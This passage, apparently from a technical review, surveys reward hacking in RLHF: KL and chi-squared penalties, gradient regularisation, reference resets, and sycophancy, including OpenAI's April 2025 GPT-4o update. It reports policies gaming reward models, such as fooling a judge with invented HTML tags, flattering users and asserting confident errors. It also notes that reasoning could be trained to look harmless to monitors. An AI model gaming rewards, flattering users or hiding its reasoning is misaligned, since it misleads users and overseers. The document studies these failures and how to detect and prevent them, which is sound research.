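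Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain why the chi-squared divergence is a suitable measure when the reward model learns from the reference model's responses. Such a reward model has a small mean squared error on those responses. Its average error under another policy is at most about the square root of the product of that mean squared error and one plus the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. The exploit adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error, because the reward model is off by 100,000 on a response that the reference model produces once in a trillion times. One plus the chi-squared divergence is a million here, so the square root of the product is 100, which equals the false gain in proxy reward.

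### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation $c$ between proxy and true rewards on the reference model's responses. They define reward hacking as optimising a positively correlated proxy and ending with a lower true reward than the reference model's. If Δ is the change in an expected reward and σ its standard deviation under the reference model, they prove that

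$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1 - c^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

We can see why by measuring both rewards in standard deviations from their means. The proxy is then $c$ times the true reward plus a remainder that has variance $1 - c^2$ and is uncorrelated with the true reward. A policy can gain proxy reward by favouring responses with a large remainder, but this gain cannot exceed the square-root term, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

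In the three-response example, the correlation is 0.54. For the policy that shifts probability from A to B, the theorem guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.01, and it actually rises by 0.30. The bound is conservative, but it handles the exploit well. Adding the exploit lowers the correlation only to 0.53, so the proxy still looks reasonable on ordinary samples. However, in the objective that Laidlaw and colleagues derive from the bound, giving the exploit a probability of 0.001 adds 100 and subtracts about 455, which lowers the objective overall.

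The theorem does not guarantee that training will find a policy for which the bound is positive. Choosing the right penalty strength also requires knowing how well the learned reward correlates with the true reward. Nobody can compute the true reward, but a developer could estimate the correlation from human ratings of a sample.

### Tests and costs of chi-squared penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best coefficient for each penalty.

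| Training | True reward (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 (0.80) |
| KL penalty | 16.81 (0.27) |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 (0.07) |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. The chi-squared penalty's lead of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so its clearer benefit is more consistent results across runs. The larger reward model could also be hacked with enough optimisation, so its scores are limited evidence of quality.

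Huang and colleagues apply the idea to Direct Preference Optimization rather than policy-gradient training. Their method replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio in the loss with the ratio plus its logarithm. They prove that the amount by which the resulting policy falls short of any other policy shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, at a rate that depends on how well the data cover that other policy. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, bounded rewards and a model class that contains the optimal policy.

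An example from Huang and colleagues shows how sensitive a KL penalty can be to its coefficient, β. The reference model gives a sound response, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time, and gives each of two rare responses once in 2,000 samples on average. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The reward model may then give a worthless one the top score of 1. At β = 0.145, the KL-penalised optimum loses 0.03 of true reward compared with always giving the sound response. Halving β raises the loss to 0.25, because the worthless response then appears half the time. At that lower β, replacing the KL penalty with half the chi-squared divergence limits the worthless response to 0.4% of samples. Huang and colleagues also use a more elaborate construction to argue that in some problems no value of β makes the KL penalty work well.

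The main drawback of a chi-squared penalty is that it penalises large changes whether they are good or bad. If the twelve flourishes were real improvements, making each 62% likely would still produce a chi-squared divergence of about 17 million. Probability ratios for whole responses also vary enormously, so the penalty can make gradients very noisy. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the best β depends on unknown quantities, and they know of no way to choose it from data.

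When an agent acts over many steps, small changes in each action can accumulate and lead to situations the reference policy rarely reached. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the divergence between the two policies' distributions of situations and actions. No formula gives this divergence directly, so they must also train a second network alongside the policy, which estimates the divergence by learning to tell the two distributions apart.

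### Changing the reward instead of limiting the policy

Wang and colleagues call KL control a "last-resort hedge". It limits the possible damage from a wrong reward by restricting the optimiser to a smaller set of policies, but the optimiser still maximises the wrong reward. Their own method adjusts the rewards instead. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) has a similar aim and starts from the correlated proxies of Laidlaw and colleagues.

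Standard distributionally robust optimisation chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward. If the scores for a prompt may be wrong by δ points in total, the worst case is that the true reward of the policy's most common response is δ points below its score, so the method spreads probability across responses. Wang and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, so they minimise worst-case regret instead. They prove that if the proxy ranks every response correctly, their solution's true reward is at least as high as that of the standard solution.

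That condition excludes the fabrication C. In the three-response example, the scores have a total error of 5 points, all of it on C. With δ = 5, the standard method gives each response a third of the probability, for an expected true reward of −0.33. The regret method gives C 67% of the probability, for an expected true reward of −1.07. Both are worse than the reference model's 0.27.

The experiments used a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and a proxy that agreed with the gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The rewards below are gains over the initial policy, averaged over five runs.

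| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret method, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret method, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Standard robust optimisation | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The full version did best, but the simpler one did worse than plain PPO, so the gain depends on the details of the correction. The full version smooths the bonus over several responses and increases δ as the policy drifts. Wang and colleagues set the initial δ by comparing proxy scores with those of a stronger reward model, which gives the method some information about the proxy's errors. None of the runs included a KL penalty in the loss, so the experiment does not test whether correcting the reward works better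 than limiting the divergence.

The regret method would not stop the one-in-a-trillion exploit either. Its bonus goes to responses with high scores that the policy still gives rarely, which describes the exploit exactly. The rule for increasing δ also relies on KL divergence. Wang and colleagues justify it with a bound on the average reward error, which holds for any λ > 0:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{error}] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda \cdot \text{error}}\big]\Big).$$

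They treat the last term as a constant and increase δ with the KL divergence. But with heavy-tailed errors, that term is infinite for every λ, so the bound gives no guarantee. In the exploit example, with their coefficient of 10, the KL divergence of 0.02 nats increases δ by only 0.2, while the average error is 100.

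## Flat optima, gradient regularisation and reference resets

The methods covered so far either restrict the policy or adjust the scores. Ackermann and colleagues instead try to steer training towards policies whose responses the reward model scores accurately. They argue that reward hacking often occurs at a sharp peak of the proxy reward, where a small change in the policy's weights would lose much of the gain. They expect the reward model to be more accurate at flat optima.

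Ideally, training would maximise the expected proxy reward minus the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the current policy's responses. But measuring that loss requires new comparisons throughout training. Gradient regularisation replaces it with the squared length of the policy gradient, which needs no labels:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\, \|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2.$$

Here $J$ is the expected proxy reward without a KL penalty, and γ sets the strength of the regularisation.

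### What the gradient norm measures

Sharpness describes how the expected proxy reward changes with the weights, whereas the Fisher matrix depends only on the policy's probabilities. If the reward model gave every response the same score, the proxy reward would be flat in every direction, but the Fisher matrix would stay the same.

The gradient norm measures sharpness only indirectly. The gradient is zero at the top of a peak, however sharp the peak, so the penalty acts mainly on the way up, where a sharp peak has steep sides. The norm also depends on the arbitrary scale of the weights. In the three-response example (useless reply A, good answer B, overrated fabrication C), the squared norm at the reference model is 0.09, but storing C's logit as $10w$ raises it to 0.16 without changing the policy.

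Measuring the gradient's length with the inverse Fisher matrix would remove this dependence. With separate logits, $g^\top F^{-1} g$ equals the variance of the proxy reward, which is 0.28 in the example. A small gradient may therefore mean only that the reward model gives all the likely responses similar scores. Razin and colleagues found that training stalls under this same condition.

### From flat optima to accurate rewards

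The theoretical argument has three steps.

1. **A small gradient norm favours flat maxima.** A maximum is flat if moving the weights by up to some distance lowers the expected proxy reward only slightly. By the mean value theorem, the change in reward between two nearby settings of the weights is at most the distance between them times the gradient norm somewhere in between.
2. **Flatness in the weights implies flatness in the responses.** This step extends a 2025 result by Lee and Yoon. It assumes that a response is a point in a continuous space and that the policy produces it by adding Gaussian noise to a mean set by the weights. A small change in the weights then shifts the mean. If such shifts barely affect the expected reward, and the proxy reward is smooth, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different scores.
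3. **Such pairs imply errors in the reward model.** Suppose the true reward is smooth, so two similar responses differ by at most $m$ in true reward. If their proxy scores differ by more than $K$, and $K > m$, the reward model must be wrong about the pair.

If $P$ is the probability that two sampled responses form such a pair, the reward model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(m)\big)^2\, P.$$

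With $K = 3$, $m = 0.5$ and $P$ = 10%, this is 0.022 nats.

Language models do not meet these assumptions. Their responses are sequences of discrete tokens, so there is no mean to shift and no obvious distance between two responses. Changing one digit can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so the true reward is not smooth if distance is the number of changed tokens. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, for example with the model's internal states.

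Even under the assumptions, the argument does not prove that the reward is accurate at a flat optimum. Flatness limits how many similar responses get very different scores, but the reward model can also be wrong about other pairs. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not rule out convergence to flat regions where the reward is incorrect.

### The algorithm and its cost

Differentiating the squared norm directly would involve second derivatives. The algorithm approximates them with two ordinary gradients of the loss, $-J$.

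1. Sample and score a batch of responses, and compute the gradient $g_1$.
2. Shift the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \varepsilon g_1$, where ε is small.
3. Compute the gradient $g_2$ at the shifted weights, using the same responses and scores.
4. Restore the original weights and pass this gradient to the optimiser:

$$g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2 - g_1).$$

The difference divided by ε approximates half the gradient of the squared norm. Ackermann and colleagues used ε = 0.001 throughout. In their mathematics experiments γ was also 0.001, so $g_1$ cancels and the update uses only the gradient at the shifted weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an older method for finding flat optima, works in much the same way.

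In principle, the shifted policy should generate new responses for step 3. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, new responses gave a better win rate than reused ones at the weakest regularisation (53.0% compared with 48.7%) but a worse one at the three stronger settings (39.3% compared with 47.6% at the strongest). New responses likely did worse there because they add sampling noise, which the factor γ/ε multiplies, whereas reusing responses makes most of the noise cancel in $g_2 - g_1$. Each setting had only one run.

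The method needs an extra forward and backward pass, while a KL penalty needs only a forward pass through the reference model. In the experiments on MATH, a set of competition problems, generating responses took 7.4 seconds on average. Regularisation lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which added about 1% to the total time for generation and the update.

In the three-response example, suppose A has disappeared and the policy gives B 99% and C 1%. The gradient towards C grows as C becomes more common, and the penalty counteracts this growth. With γ = 4 and exact gradients, C rises to 8% and stops there, for an expected true reward of 0.76. Without the penalty, the policy ends up always answering C. A regularised policy that starts with more than about 37% C also ends up there, where the gradient is zero again. The penalty creates a barrier between the two flat regions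 regardless of which is better, so it would also block a real improvement if C were as good as its score.

### Results with learned reward models

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of open-ended instructions. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preferences for training the reward models and judged the final responses against reference answers.

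| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation had the highest win rate at every size, but its lead over the next-best method was less than two points for the two smaller models. All of these results include early stopping, which limits the damage from reward hacking. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the team repeated the whole pipeline, including the reward model, three times, and the table above shows the second run.

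| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1% in 29.9 min | 27.6% in 41.1 min | 38.5% in 19.8 min |
| Reference resets | 22.3% in 32.9 min | 27.1% in 35.4 min | 42.4% in 14.8 min |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.3% in 22.1 min | 29.2% in 8.5 min | 40.2% in 17.3 min |

Results differed more between pipelines than between methods. Gradient regularisation helped most when the reward model was weak, while reference resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model.

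Differences in learning rate complicate the comparison of training times. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each method on this model, and also swept it with β fixed at 0.1 for the KL penalty and γ at 0.03 for gradient regularisation. They chose 5 × 10⁻⁶ for gradient regularisation and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the other methods, from candidates of 1, 3 and 5 × 10⁻⁶. The higher rate may account for some of the time saved. The choice also suggests that a high learning rate need not increase reward hacking if something else restrains the policy.

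GPT-4.1-nano's preferences serve as the true reward here, so using it as the judge is consistent. But a higher win rate shows better agreement with that model, and people might rank the responses differently. The largest policy had 3 billion parameters, so it is also unclear how the method behaves with much larger models.

### Hacking a language-model judge

The effect was much larger when a language model judged answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was given the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and scored the response's correctness from 1 to 5. The policy also received rewards for correct formatting. The experiment used no separate reward model trained on preference comparisons. The table shows accuracy on test problems, with a rule-based checker for comparison.

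| Training | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge | 0.5B, checker | 1.5B, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 2.0% | 1.9% | 46.7% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 26.4% | 55.5% | 44.3% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 42.8% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 75.7% |

Without regularisation, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The policy had learned to get high scores for wrong answers by adding unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge had access to the correct answer. Both kinds of regularisation prevented the collapse, and gradient regularisation kept more of the true improvement.

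The 12-point lead over the KL penalty for the larger model may overstate the advantage, because the team reused β and γ from earlier experiments without tuning them for these problems and reports no variation across repeated runs. A better judge is also an alternative to regularisation. For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, training without regularisation against a 4-billion-parameter judge reached about the same accuracy as gradient regularisation with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The runs took 88 and 84 minutes respectively.

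Gradient regularisation also raised accuracy with the checker. On GSM8K, the unregularised policy focused too much on the formatting rewards. On MATH, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.6% with gradient regularisation and 54.8% without. Ackermann and colleagues describe the unregularised run as hacking the reward by focusing on easy questions, but their figures only partly support this. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose by 0.9 points on the easiest group of questions and fell on the other four. However, the drop was largest on the second-easiest group (2.3 points) and smallest on the hardest (0.9 points).

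### The gradient norm as a warning sign

Training programs already compute the gradient norm, so using it as a warning sign of reward hacking would require little extra computation. In the unregularised run with the language-model judge, the norm rose as the hacking began.

To test the link with reward-model accuracy, Ackermann and colleagues trained a Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. They measured sharpness by perturbing the weights 32 times and recording the largest drop in proxy reward. They also measured the training reward model's loss on pairs of the current policy's responses, using labels from a gold reward model. After each reset, the gradient norm spiked while the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and reward-model loss all fell.

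A spike can also occur during normal, fast learning, so a high norm alone does not show that the policy is exploiting the reward model. A high norm would be more suspicious late in training, after the reward had stabilised, but the experiments do not establish a threshold.

In another test, strong gradient regularisation reduced the reward model's loss below its initial value, which neither a KL penalty nor resets did. This is the most direct evidence that the method leads to responses the reward model can rank. However, the loss also depends on how easy the policy's responses are to tell apart, so a lower loss may not mean the responses are better.

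Studies of image generators, whose continuous outputs fit the theory better, provide similar evidence. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) tracked how sharply a reward model's score responded to small image changes during training of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 and −0.67 with two measures of human preference. However, those measures are themselves learned models, and quantities that drift steadily during a run can correlate without one causing the other.

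### Reference resets

A reference reset replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with a copy of the current policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses resets in long training runs on reasoning tasks because the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates. Ackermann and colleagues reset at fixed intervals, usually every 200 steps, and continue training after the reward has levelled off. They propose instead that resets help because each interval gives the policy time to reach a flatter region, as ordinary gradient descent has a mild tendency to find flat optima, mostly late in training.

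They tested this on TL;DR with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's summary higher than the human-written one.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO with a fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

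Resets gave large gains in three of the four cases and made almost no difference for Qwen2.5 1.5B. They changed the results of Direct Preference Optimization by less than two points in either direction. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because the method has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

In theory, resets should be equivalent to a weaker KL penalty. Each round multiplies the policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ if it converges, so after $k$ rounds

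$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{k\, r(y)/\beta},$$

which is the optimal policy for a fixed reference and a coefficient of $\beta/k$. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore match one long run at β = 0.06. In the experiment, the two approaches did reach similar proxy rewards, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. No fixed β matched them. Lowering β to $\beta/k$ in round $k$ while keeping the original reference helped, but was still worse than resetting.

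These results rule out a weaker penalty as the full explanation, but they do not show that flatness is the cause. A recent reference also limits how fast the policy changes, and Zhang and Ba's analysis of moving references suggests that this can turn an ordinary gradient step into an approximate natural-gradient step. The form of the penalty may also matter, because the team put the penalty in the loss, where the usual estimator is close to the intended penalty only when the policy is near the reference model, and resets keep the two close.

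Explicit gradient regularisation did less well in the summarisation experiments. In tests of its design choices on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, its best win rate was 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for a tuned KL penalty and 78.1% for resets. The comparison is rough because those tests used one run per setting and may have been shorter. But the evidence that gradient regularisation outperforms a KL penalty against a learned reward model comes only from AlpacaFarm.

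### Independent tests and flat but wrong optima

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested gradient regularisation by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole in the prompt. They measured the true reward on problems without the loophole.

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
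|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions (rank 5) | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

Gradient regularisation delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Deng and colleagues propose a method that did. It first trains briefly on clean examples, finds the main directions in which the weights change, and then restricts the reinforcement-learning gradients to those directions. The clean examples give it information about the intended task that the other methods lack. The study is preliminary, and its learning rate of 10⁻⁵ was twice the rate that Ackermann and colleagues chose for gradient regularisation. Still, a loophole that works reliably on many prompts could well be a broad, flat optimum, which is the case their theory leaves open.

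Shared weights can make such loopholes easier to learn when the same error is rewarded across many problems. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a faulty checker. When the checker accepted a particular wrong answer on only one problem, training on the other problems lowered that answer's probability through the shared weights, but when it accepted the answer on every problem, training on the others raised it. For an error accepted everywhere, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong rose by an average of 3 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.001, which was within the margin of error, and by 60 points at 0.003. The outcome can thus depend strongly on the learning rate, though the experiment did not test gradient regularisation.

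Another approach looks for fragility in the reward model instead of the policy. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse the sign of a response's advantage. Let $h$ be the reward model's internal representation of the response, $\bar h$ the group's average and $A$ the advantage. The smallest such change is

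$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\|h - \bar h\|}.$$

Their method gives less weight to responses with a small Δ. In tests on TL;DR and AlpacaFarm, it had the highest win rate under a gold reward model in most settings. But the advantage is the product of the last layer's weights and $h - \bar h$, so Δ depends only on the angle between those two vectors, not on the size of the advantage. If the reward model overrates a fabrication because the fabrication's representation lies far along the direction of the last layer's weights, Δ is large and the fabrication keeps most of its weight.

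## Consequences for the safety of trained models

Errors in a reward model become a safety problem when training turns them into learned behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. By the covariance identity, a behaviour becomes more common if the sampled responses that show it tend to score higher than those that don't, whatever the reason.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with what a user says or implies even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimising a learned reward increases it. Take a prompt that expresses a false belief, and let $p$ be the probability that the reference model agrees with it. Under the KL-penalised optimum, this probability changes by

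$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big),$$

where $m$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's agreeing or correcting responses, and $Z$ is the average over all its responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the larger of the two.

When the KL coefficient β is large, only the average scores matter, but as β falls, a few very high scores can dominate. Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and every correction scores 0.5. Of the agreeing responses, 95% score 0 and the most charming 5% score 4, for an average of 0.2. At β = 3, agreement falls slightly, to 29%, but at β = 1 it rises to 49%. A pilot run with a strong KL penalty could therefore show flattery falling even though a full run with a weaker penalty would increase it. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$,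 agreement rises less if the reference model rarely agrees to begin with. With the same scores and β = 1, a reference model that agreed 1% of the time would rise only to 2.2%.

The difference in scores must come from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing responses get the higher average score if and only if the average log odds of labellers choosing them in these pairs are positive. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the labellers exactly and that the reward model fits it perfectly. The average log odds can be negative even when labellers choose the agreeing response more often than not. For example, if they choose it 60% of the time in 90% of the pairs and 1% of the time in the other 10%, the average log odds are −0.09, so corrections score higher on average.

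Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by taking factual questions and adding either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Increasing n in best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

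A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the corresponding supervised model, even though correction scored higher than agreement on most prompts. Larger score differences on the prompts where agreement scored higher could explain this, but the comparison does not isolate a cause. The scored responses came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, so they may differ from those a policy would produce without that instruction.

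### Length and confident error

The same reasoning applies to length. Suppose response lengths for a prompt have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3. Responses from the KL-penalised optimum are then on average 30/β tokens longer than the reference model's, or 60 tokens longer at β = 0.5. Part of such a correlation can be an error, since a reward model may score responses too low for being short, as Stiennon and colleagues' model did.

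Length can also grow for reasons unrelated to the reward. GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so it penalises long bad answers less per token than short ones. A team can check whether the reward model or the gradient estimate is responsible by computing the covariance of length and score among responses to the same prompt. If responses grow longer while this covariance is near zero, the gradient estimate is the more likely cause.

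Confident errors can become more common when labellers reward a firm tone and cannot check the facts. In the hypothetical case below, the reward model scores every confident answer 1 and every admission of uncertainty 0.

| Response | Reference model | KL-penalised optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 30% | 53% |
| Confident and wrong | 20% | 35% |
| Admits uncertainty | 50% | 12% |

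A benchmark that counts only right answers would show a large improvement, from 30% to 53%. But if a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the expected true reward falls from −0.10 to −0.18. In both columns, 40% of the model's confident answers are wrong, so it gives more right answers only because it expresses uncertainty less often.

Ackermann and colleagues measured a more extreme case, in which the scores of a policy trained against a language-model judge rose while its accuracy fell to 2%. Flattery and confident error can also occur together. Shapira and colleagues give the example of mathematical proofs, where a model that goes along with a user's mistake can produce a confident but incorrect answer.

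### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains updates to GPT‑4o with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy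 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had already blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

A small change in the weights on the reward signals can reverse which behaviour training favours. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal and 20% on the ratings, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points. With 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points. More optimisation reduces flattery in the first case and increases it in the second.

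The episode is therefore evidence about the reward rather than the optimiser. OpenAI's account does not give the algorithm, the learning rate or the KL divergence from the earlier model, so it does not show whether gentler training would have helped. In the numerical example, a stronger KL penalty would have reduced the rise in flattery but not reversed it. The evidence about the reward is also limited, because OpenAI changed several things at once, reports no experiment that removed one signal at a time, and calls its explanation an early assessment.

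User ratings may be especially prone to this problem because the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that such feedback produces more sycophantic models than independent labelling does, since people who hold a false belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests missed the change. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied on measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it had the same bias as the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the user data were positive.

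Two days after the rollout, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) to reduce the effect. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch even when user metrics look good. It also planned an early testing phase with volunteers.

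### Whether trained behaviours spread

A faulty reward may cause damage beyond the tasks it covers. Training a model on problematic behaviour in one domain can make it misbehave in others. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training* reports a test of whether good behaviour also spreads. OpenAI researchers added a small share of realistic conversations to the usual reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness about reasoning and accepting correction.

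The resulting model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered topics including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and health. Training only on health conversations improved results on reward hacking and detecting deception, and training without health or science data still improved the health results. The model also resisted harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning better than the baseline did.

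OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, and improvement on a benchmark does not guarantee better behaviour in use. But if rewarded traits spread this readily, a team cannot assume that a model will use a rewarded shortcut only on the kinds of prompts it was trained on, so the team needs to test it on other kinds.

### What a training team can watch

No single measurement separates real improvement from exploitation of the reward model, but the common ones fail in different ways.

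| Sign | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference model | How far the policy has moved on average | Whether the change is good; large changes on a few prompts; rare responses that have become far more likely |
| Score under a held-out reward model | Gains that depend on one reward model's errors | Errors that both reward models share |
| Gradient norm | A sudden change in what training reinforces | The difference between hacking and fast learning; a hack that training has already settled on |
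| Response length | Padding | Hacks that leave length unchanged; the difference between padding and useful detail |
| Entropy | Collapse onto a few kinds of answer | Bad answers that vary; the normal fall as a policy improves |
| Human review | Errors that all the learned scores share | Rare behaviour; answers that mislead the reviewers too |

It is more useful to check whether a held-out reward model's score is still rising than to measure its gap from the training reward model's score. Independent noise in the training score is enough to widen that gap from the first step, even if quality never falls.

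The covariance identity can give an earlier warning. For each prompt in a batch, the team computes the covariance between the training score and the held-out score across the sampled responses, then averages over prompts. A shrinking positive value means further training will improve the held-out score less, and a negative value suggests further training will lower it. The prediction is exact only for the natural gradient with a separate logit for each response, so a negative value is not enough reason to stop training.

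Reviewers are the only check in the table that doesn't rely on a learned score or a simple statistic, but they read few responses. If a behaviour occurs in one response in 1,000, a reviewer who reads 200 has an 82% chance of never seeing it. Prompts designed to provoke a known behaviour, such as stating false claims to test for sycophancy, find it far more efficiently, but they don't help find behaviours that nobody has thought of.

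With reasoning models, a team can also read the chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. This is informative only if training doesn't reward the content of that text. Otherwise, the policy could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it does. OpenAI disclosed that graders had read chains of thought during some of its reinforcement learning. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had made the models harder to monitor.

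### A stopping rule

A team can combine several signs in a rule that it fixes before training starts. Suppose it saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and samples one response to each of 1,000 fixed prompts. A reward model trained on other labellers' comparisons scores them. Another 1,000 prompts contain false claims and measure how often the policy agrees. The rule could be:

- Count a checkpoint as an improvement only if its held-out score beats the best so far by at least 0.04. This is about two standard errors if the difference between checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.6 across prompts.
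- Stop after two checkpoints in a row without an improvement.
- Stop immediately if agreement with false claims rises more than 5 percentage points above its starting level.
- Keep the last checkpoint that counted as an improvement and stayed within the limit on agreement.

The numbers below are invented.

| Step | KL (nats) | Training score | Held-out score | Agreement with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
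| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 20% |
| 200 | 5 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 21% |
| 300 | 9 | 1.40 | 0.82 | 22% |
| 400 | 14 | 1.70 | 0.84 | 26% |
| 500 | 20 | 1.95 | 0.78 | 31% |

At step 400, agreement is 6 points above its starting level, so the run stops and the team keeps the checkpoint from step 300. Without the limit on agreement, the run would have continued to step 500. The held-out score rises by 0.02 at step 400, which is too little to count, and falls at step 500, so the team would still have returned to step 300. The training score gives no reason to stop at any point, and step 400 would have been within a KL limit of 15 nats.

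People should then compare the chosen checkpoint with an earlier one without knowing which is which. If they prefer step 300 to step 200 in 53% of 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 points either way. A cautious team would keep step 200, since the evidence does not show that the extra 4 nats improved anything.

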